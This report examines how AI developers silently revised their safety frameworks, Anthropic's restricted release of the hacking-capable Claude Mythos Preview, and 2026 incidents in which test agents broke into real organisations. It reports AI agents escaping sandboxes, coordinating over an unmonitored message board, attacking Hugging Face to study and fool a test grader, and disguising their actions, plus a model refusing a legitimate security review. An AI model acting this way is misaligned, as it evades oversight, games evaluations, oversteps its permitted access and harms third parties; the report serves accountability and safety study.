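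In a September 2026 study, Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how often a reader could learn about material changes to a safety framework from the company's own account of the changes. A silent revision is a material change that this account does not identify. The study covers the twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Seven of them had published at least two versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

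A commitment is any statement, from "must" down to "may", that binds the company to a practice. Zhu looked for each one in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted new commitments separately. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, the strength of the obligation, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Rewording that kept the same force did not count.

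For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The account could be a list of changes, a blog post or a marked-up copy.

| Change | The company's account | How Zhu classed it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta no longer rules out releasing a "high" risk model, and may release it with sufficient protections | States the change | Announced |
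| Microsoft will discuss improving its framework at least every twelve months, instead of every six | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partly announced |
| Anthropic will no longer keep a list of further capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Does not mention it | Silent |

Zhu calculated two rates, because people can disagree about whether a vague mention counts:

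Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The share not fully announced was 67% (the strict rate), and the share not mentioned at all was 31% (the lenient rate).

Anthropic removed a list from its policy that had contained one capability, cyber operations. None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.0 is about hacking. Anthropic also moved its plans for security audits to a separate compliance document, which covers them in less detail, and did not mention the move in its account of the changes.

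In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The change log entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, describing the update as a comprehensive rewrite and linking to the post for a summary. On a plain reading, that falls short of the promise. Anthropic published marked-up copies for five other revisions but not for this one, its largest. But it keeps the old versions on its website, and without them outsiders would have found it much harder to discover what was missing.

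Zhu's main results come from eight revisions, shown below, that the companies explained in prose or in a list of changes. The last column leaves out new commitments.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Share of changed commitments that became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
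| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Across these eight revisions, 64% of material changes counted as silent under the strict reading and 30% under the lenient one. The table is not a ranking of honesty, since it leaves out xAI, which was less open than every company listed. xAI made 88 material changes in four revisions and published no account of any of them, so it has no rate.

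Longer accounts did not reliably help. Zhu counted more than 14,000 words but only three separate items in Anthropic's account of version 3.0. Companies that listed more individual changes tended to have lower rates, though eight revisions are too few to be confident about this.

### How much the figures can bear

Including xAI's revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also made the commitment stronger in another way, and without these mixed cases the share is 70%. The 75% figure also leaves out 173 new commitments, and counting those as changes lowers it to about 48%. These shares don't measure how important each change was. Losing one promise to pause may matter more or less than gaining ten promises to write reports, depending on whether the company would have kept the promise to pause.

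On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. A merely disorganised company would probably omit both about equally often. Zhu thinks the difference better fits organisations that describe what they add and say less about what they loosen, but does not claim to know anyone's motives. The people writing the accounts may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts.

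On the lenient reading, companies failed to mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, so the difference almost vanishes. They were more likely to describe weakenings vaguely, for example by naming a subject without indicating that the commitment had become weaker. Vagueness is less serious than concealment, but it makes it almost as hard for readers to find out what a company still promises.

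The study's largest weakness is that nobody independent of Zhu classified the changes by hand. Zhu wrote the rules, used Anthropic's Claude models to help apply them, and settled the disputed cases. The check came from other runs and versions of Claude, which agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether a company had announced them. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so it depends heavily on judgement. The strict rate was more stable, moving only from 67% to 64%.

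If Zhu counts changed sections instead of single commitments, the rates fall to 49% and 20%. No comparable figures exist for other industries, so we can't tell whether AI companies are unusually bad at this.

Some of Zhu's choices favoured the companies. Version 2.2 included a promise to delete a model's weights if Anthropic could not secure them. Zhu classed the removal of this promise as announced because Anthropic had written that its commitments would become "more realistic", though few readers would have guessed from that phrase that the promise was gone.

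### What the law requires when a policy changes

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives large developers 30 days after materially modifying their safety frameworks to publish the new version and a justification. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year. They must attach a changelog to each update, explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

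A company can give a reason for changing its policy without disclosing what changed. Suppose a company used to promise outside tests before every release and now promises only to consider them. It could write that it has "updated its approach to outside testing to reflect the growing maturity of the field". That reason may be true, but it does not reveal that the promise was weakened. The European rule comes closer to requiring this disclosure, because a changelog must cover how the framework changed, but a company could argue that a sentence about "outside testing" satisfies it.

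Zhu proposes that companies be required to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the policy. A marked-up copy would meet most of this need with very little work. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, it described two minor updates and some smaller edits for style and clarity, but Zhu found five material changes. The marked-up copy showed all five, while Anthropic's written summaries failed to identify two of them clearly. A list would still be useful, because a marked-up copy doesn't separate material changes from punctuation edits and would be nearly unreadable for a complete rewrite.

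The new laws have not yet made the accounts noticeably clearer. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. A law that required developers to disclose every change could also still allow them to weaken their policies in any way.

### Whether a safety policy should be easy to change

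Some revisions reflect what a company has learned. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety buffer between a model's tested abilities and the danger threshold, but its researchers found that they could not measure such a buffer confidently. The policy also required tests every three months, which Anthropic found rushed its teams. In 2024 Anthropic admitted to finishing one round three days late and lengthened the interval to six months. If a company could not correct such rules, it would have to break them or pretend to follow them, so it would probably write vaguer rules from the start.

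A promise that a company can withdraw at any time is useful as a statement of what the company currently intends, but it is a poor guide to what the company will do under pressure. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back" when something looks wrong with a model. A policy that the developer can rewrite works only if the developer is willing to hold the model back, because it doesn't require the developer to do so.

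Anthropic changed its testing interval because it had learned something about tests, but it dropped its general promise to pause mostly because of what it had concluded about its competitors and governments. Both can be good reasons. The second kind makes it easier for a company to decide that a convenient change is also wise, so the company should provide more evidence when it relies on such reasons.

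Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which can mean no notice, and SB 53 gives developers 30 days after a material change to publish it. If a company had to announce a weaker promise several months ahead, and keep the old one for models already in training, it could still correct its mistakes, but it would find it much harder to drop a promise just as it was about to become difficult to keep for a particular model.

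## Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would not sell its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive security work.

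*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a word) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days what it had learned.

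Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview. But it wrote in the same announcement that it wanted customers to be able to use equally capable models "at scale" once it had safeguards that blocked the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test those safeguards on a less risky model first.

In the system card, Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for hacking, did not require the restriction. Because the decision was voluntary, it is better evidence of caution than obeying a rule would have been. But outsiders therefore had no published standard for judging whether the restriction was necessary or when it should end.

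The 244-page card includes some unflattering material. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, an early version of the model escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and posted details of the escape on public websites. Anthropic had made an early version available to its staff on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect and six weeks before it published the card.

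### What people could check in April

Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It named three examples that the software's maintainers had already fixed: a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security; a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video; and a group of flaws in Linux. Any competent programmer could confirm that these flaws were real by comparing the old code with the repaired code.

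The three examples were not equally serious. Anthropic's announcement listed the FFmpeg flaw alongside the other two, but *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post published the same day, said that this flaw was not critical and would be hard to use in an attack. The post also reported that the OpenBSD flaw was the most serious result of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000.

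More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding them made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published hashes (short strings of characters, each computed from a document) of some unreleased findings. When Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that the text has not changed since April, though not that the text is true.

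The figure of "thousands" of serious flaws was an extrapolation. Security contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the rest were similar, the remaining reports would include more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high severity. A sample of 198 is big enough for a decent estimate if it resembles the rest, but Anthropic first sent the contractors the flaws it considered most severe.

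### The case that it was marketing

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given a false-positive rate (how often the model reported a flaw that wasn't there). In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she added that withholding the model "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims".

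Both omissions matter. If existing tools could find the same flaws, attackers could use those tools, and withholding Mythos would protect nobody. If most of the model's reports were wrong, an attacker would still need an expert to sort through them. Anthropic did let some outsiders, including government bodies, test the model, but it chose them.

The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar objection in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. He called the published examples a "highlight reel" and pointed out that agreement about severity doesn't show how many false alarms the model raised before anyone filtered its output. Researchers had found that similar models could catch nearly every real bug but also invent convincing flaws in correct code. Flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* noted that the cybersecurity section of the long system card contains neither a count of the flaws nor a false-positive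 rate.

Some sceptics also doubted that the ability was new. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, recalled that Anthropic had credited its previous model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws, some of them decades old. Mythos scored 83.1% on one well-known security benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a clear improvement but not a new kind of ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, soon did about as well as Mythos on most such benchmarks.

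Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* stressed how keen Anthropic was to sell to large companies and governments. Many of the launch partners were large companies. A product that only a few famous firms may use looks powerful, and free credits give those firms time to grow dependent on it.

On the day of the announcement, the independent developer Simon Willison sided with Anthropic in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026). He acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected the caution to be warranted in this case. We need evidence from people Anthropic does not control to find out whether it exaggerated.

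### What maintainers found

Maintainers had noticed a change before the announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports used to be so poor that they were funny, but "something happened a month ago, and the world switched." His account supports the claim that AI models were finding real flaws, but it doesn't show that Mythos was special, because he was describing reports produced with AI tools generally.

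Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides a more direct comparison. It found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. That is a large difference on real software, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

The least flattering account came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool used in phones, cars and servers worldwide. Anthropic's programme had offered him access to the model, but after weeks of delay somebody else ran it on curl's code and sent him the results. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability*, reported that the model listed five "confirmed" security flaws. His team spent several hours checking them and found three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one real flaw of low severity. He concluded that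 the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

Stenberg qualified this conclusion. Programmers have tested curl more thoroughly than almost any other software, and other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so few easy flaws remained. The scan was therefore a fair test of whether Mythos could find what its rivals had missed, and it found little, but the result is a poor guide to how the model would perform on ordinary software. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not security flaws, with hardly any false alarms.

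He also disputed that Mythos was unique, writing that all modern AI models were now good at finding security flaws and that anyone with time could use them for it. If he is right, the danger was wider than Anthropic suggested in its announcement, because such models were already on sale.

Anthropic's answer is that it worried most about the model's ability to build complete attacks out of the flaws it found, rather than its ability to find them (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). In one of Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that most of the benchmarks on which GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos measure general hacking skill, whereas Anthropic's claim was about discovering unknown flaws and using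 them. This is a good reply to the sceptics, but it relies on figures from Anthropic.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests and compared Mythos with other companies' models. In some of the tests, a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos's results on easier tasks were close to those of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

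Mythos stood out more in a long simulated attack on a company's network. The simulation has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to complete it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Mythos could not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

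The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

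*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. The earlier version had completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and with so few attempts the rise to 6 could easily be luck. The success on the second simulation is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before.

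These tests partly address Khlaaf's objection, since AISI had no stake in selling the model and published the model's failures too. They support Anthropic's claim that the model could carry out attacks. They couldn't measure the false-positive rate she asked for, because that depends on how the model behaves on ordinary code, where nobody knows in advance what flaws it contains.

### Counting the repairs

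Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, halfway to its 90-day deadline, after using Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The update, again titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave something close to a false-positive rate. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real and 9.4% were false alarms. The false-positive rate for the model's raw output, which Schneier had asked about, was probably higher, because in Anthropic's April tests the model had screened its own findings before any person saw them.

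The model's severity ratings were less reliable. The reviewers agreed that 1,094 of the 1,587 real flaws (69%) were high or critical. In April, Anthropic had reported 89% exact agreement on its sample of 198. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the small early sample seems to have overstated the model's accuracy. If the May results hold for all 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical, nearly 3,900 of them are serious, so "thousands" was a reasonable estimate.

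Patches are better evidence than reviewers' opinions that the reported flaws are real. Anthropic pays the reviewers, while maintainers are mostly short of time and have little reason to fix flaws that don't exist. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May totals for reports and patches to a public mailing list, creating an independent record of the starting point. The November figures come from the same dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) continues to update.

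| Flaws in open-source software, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model or models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The 629 patches are good evidence that the models found hundreds of real defects, though not all of them were severe. The low share of reports with patches is only weak evidence that the rest were not real, because repairs take time. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and that it was probably missing some unannounced patches. Progress was still slow. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

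By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them to be real. Anthropic's figure includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about security flaws, checked the figures about five months after the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in its detailed ledger. The ledger also contained 245 withdrawn findings, which made him doubt the claimed accuracy. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, so poor bookkeeping may explain part of the mismatch. Companies can also withdraw findings that aren't false.

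His comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude placed 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers placed only 51.3% in them. Maintainers may play down problems in their own software, but they know best how people use it. Outside reviewers had also already lowered many of Claude's ratings in May.

Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of flaws has therefore held up well, but its claim about their severity has held up less well. The counts can't show whether Mythos was uniquely dangerous, because the November figures cover all of Anthropic's models, including ones the public could buy.

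### The June release

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released two models of the same class, Claude Fable 5 for anyone to buy and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners. According to mythos.one, an unofficial site that collects Anthropic's public statements, Fable 5 passes high-risk questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a person who asks for help with an attack gets either a less capable model's answer or no answer. Mythos 5 lifts some of these restrictions.

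Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thought the release exposed a pattern he called "Scare, hype, release". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that Anthropic had frightened the press, watched its valuation jump, "tacked some guardrails on" and put the model on sale. He traced the pattern back to GPT-2. Several people behind the decision to initially withhold GPT-2, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later founded Anthropic.

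Anthropic had changed the safeguards before the June release, as it had said it would. Its April announcement said that partners would get access first, and that safeguards would follow before wider access to models of the same class. So the June release does not show that Anthropic had reversed itself. The overlap in people is also weak evidence about their motives, since it is consistent both with their having learned a publicity trick in 2019 and with their having believed in holding back dangerous models all along.

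Marcus has a stronger point about the safeguards. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 only 18 days later. The new safeguards may have been nearly ready in May, but Anthropic had never said what test they had to pass, so readers could not tell whether they met the standard it had in mind in April or a lower one.

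Marcus also noted that the world had not ended. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, but this resulted from a failure in its own testing, not from public access. As with GPT-2, the absence of a disaster could mean either that the model was harmless or that delaying its release was useful.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day, perhaps because it could not easily check each user's nationality. On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the directive. Anthropic resumed selling Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

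It is unclear how far the ban supports Anthropic. A government that generally opposed regulating AI had treated the models as a security matter, but it restricted access by nationality, which is also how a government protects a valuable technology from its rivals. Officials were also not neutral judges of the company, since the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and the two were fighting in court.

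Outsiders could not examine the government's reasons. flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, a hostile commentary, claims that the officials responsible had not read the report behind the directive. It also says that Fable 5 refused when researchers gave it code with known and planted flaws and asked for a security review. This suggests that the safeguards had some effect, though a single refusal doesn't show that they could stop a determined attacker.

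The restriction on the most capable versions outlasted the dispute. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access, and any qualifying security team could apply. Widening access to the versions with fewer safeguards makes the scarcity look less like a sales device, but it also shows that a temporary restriction had become a regular way of selling them.

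### Compared with GPT-2

OpenAI feared several possible misuses of GPT-2 but did not know how likely any of them was. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi calls OpenAI's caution a general precaution and contrasts it with the specific danger in 2026, when anyone with a credit card could have obtained attacks on widely used software if Anthropic had released the model. The contrast depends largely on trusting Anthropic's account of the model, but the maintainers' patches and AISI's tests give that account much more support than OpenAI had for its fears about fake news.

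Anthropic also gave up more than OpenAI, which had no product to sell in 2019. Anthropic lost nine weeks of public sales of its best model. Outsiders cannot estimate the loss because they do not know whether the company had enough computing power to serve the model to everyone. The $100 million in credits probably cost Anthropic much less than that to provide, and it could recover some of the expense if the partners became paying customers, which makes the credits a reducible cost in CSET's terms. A careless company in Anthropic's position might have made the same decision for the publicity, but it would have been more tempted to sell the model immediately than OpenAI was in 2019. The decision is therefore moderately good evidence of caution, and better evidence than the GPT-2 delay.

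In 2019, outsiders had to wait six months for a close copy of GPT-2 before they could test OpenAI's claims. In 2026, they could inspect a few repaired flaws on the first day, and a government institute published its own tests while the model was still withheld from the public. Both companies chose the examples that the public saw first. But OpenAI's standard agreement required partners to get approval before publishing, whereas Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos and still published an unfavorable verdict.

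Each company kept its promise to report back by a certain date, but neither said what result would end the restriction. Anthropic was more specific about its evidence, promising to publish the documents behind its hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maintainers. Anyone with the April post can therefore check whether a document appeared on time and matches its hash.

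## Incident disclosures, June to October 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April to stop strangers from using it to break into other people's computers. The break-ins that became public that summer instead happened during the developers' own tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were measuring how well their models could hack, and some of the models attacked real organisations unconnected to the tests.

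A developer decides which results go into a system card, but it has less control over news of an incident, because a victim, a contractor or a journalist may also know about it. Outsiders can therefore learn from an incident how soon a company discloses bad news about itself, and to whom.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was a system of AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves) that carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face said it detected the intrusion itself, partly with AI software that sorts security alerts, and reported it to law enforcement.

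The agents behind the attack belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in an internal hacking test with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face did not know whose model it was and wrongly suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its rules or a freely downloadable model that had no such rules. The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried to use for its investigation refused to read the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it had to use an open model on its own computers.

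Most of what the public knows about the weeks before the attack comes from the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What each company knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
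| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server. It rebuilds the server and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents on its own systems |
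| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI made the connection after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

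OpenAI went public within about a day, but that speed is only modest evidence of candour. Hugging Face was already working with forensic specialists, had gone to the authorities and held a clue that pointed to OpenAI. A company that cared only about its reputation might also have gone public, since it would have looked much worse if Hugging Face had named it first. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

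The August report deserves more credit because OpenAI included facts that nobody outside could have discovered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the most damaging of them, that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, said that the leaders handling the July server problem did not know about the message board. One team had seen agents using it in late May, and the staff who answered the June alert had also identified it, but this information had not reached the people who decided to resume testing.

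OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and predicted that many other models, including open ones, would soon be as capable. These statements are harder to assess because they also advertise the agents' abilities. The admission about missed alerts is easier to believe because a company would have no commercial reason to invent it.

### How the first accounts changed

Both companies' early statements were incomplete. Hugging Face first described unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and said it was still assessing the damage. OpenAI later reported that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions, so it could supply details that a victim might struggle to reconstruct alone.

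OpenAI's description of its model also changed. On 21 July it blamed the Hugging Face breach on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a more capable pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it described the model mainly responsible as a research prototype, similar in scale to Sol, that it had never meant to release. A reader in July could reasonably have thought that the agents came from OpenAI's next product.

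OpenAI also updated its incident page to say that Astra, its next flagship, was not involved, and that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are a failure only when a company makes them silently, because dated corrections let readers see what it knew at each point. Zhu applied the same standard to safety frameworks.

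OpenAI reported in August that on 19 July, agents running on another internal model had taken control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. That model came from the same family as Astra, though OpenAI had trained it differently. The incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, so the earlier statement about Astra was accurate, but it lacked context that would have helped readers judge whether Astra might behave similarly.

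### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. The two groups published a joint report the same day OpenAI published its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the joint report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. Around 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

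METR and Redwood also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a hacking test called ExploitGym was marked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were searching there for the test's answers, but the agents had worked out within hours how to produce those. They believed that an automated marker would read their records and fail any agent that had cheated. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, so they looked for a way to fool the marker. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the cheating check, so their efforts could not have raised their scores.

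An agent that steals an answer key is cheating, but one that studies how its developer checks its work and tries to alter the records of its own actions is closer to what people worried about losing control of AI have long described. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent disguised one action as another. These disguises were small experiments and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automated marker. The evidence supports some of the worry about AI systems evading oversight, but it does not show a conspiracy against OpenAI's staff.

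### What the investigators could see

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators complained that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts that it had found with a much simpler search. The two sets overlapped. The investigators could read the agents' unedited reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The additional visits suggest that OpenAI wanted more than an outside name on its report.

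OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. OpenAI added one of these, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company had investigated. The June alert and the July server problem both fell within the period, but the investigators could not examine how OpenAI handled them. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI is therefore the public's only source on the warnings it missed.

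The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had locked it away after the incident. That may have been a sensible security measure, but it prevented anyone from testing how the model would have behaved with different instructions or a solvable task.

The investigators also had far too much to read because most transcripts were extremely long, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the incident. METR reports that these agents made errors that people did not catch for some time, and considers this a reason for caution about its findings.

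OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They also disclosed that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report, though they stood by their conclusions.

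### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six affected the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest from April.

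The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, a security firm that Anthropic had hired. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

The most serious break-in happened because Irregular had given a fictional target the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company, attacked the real one and obtained several hundred rows of data. In another test, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public download site, and 15 real systems ran it before the site removed it about an hour later. An unnamed research model broke into a third organisation after scanning about 9,000 possible targets.

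Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its hacking tests that day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the victims.

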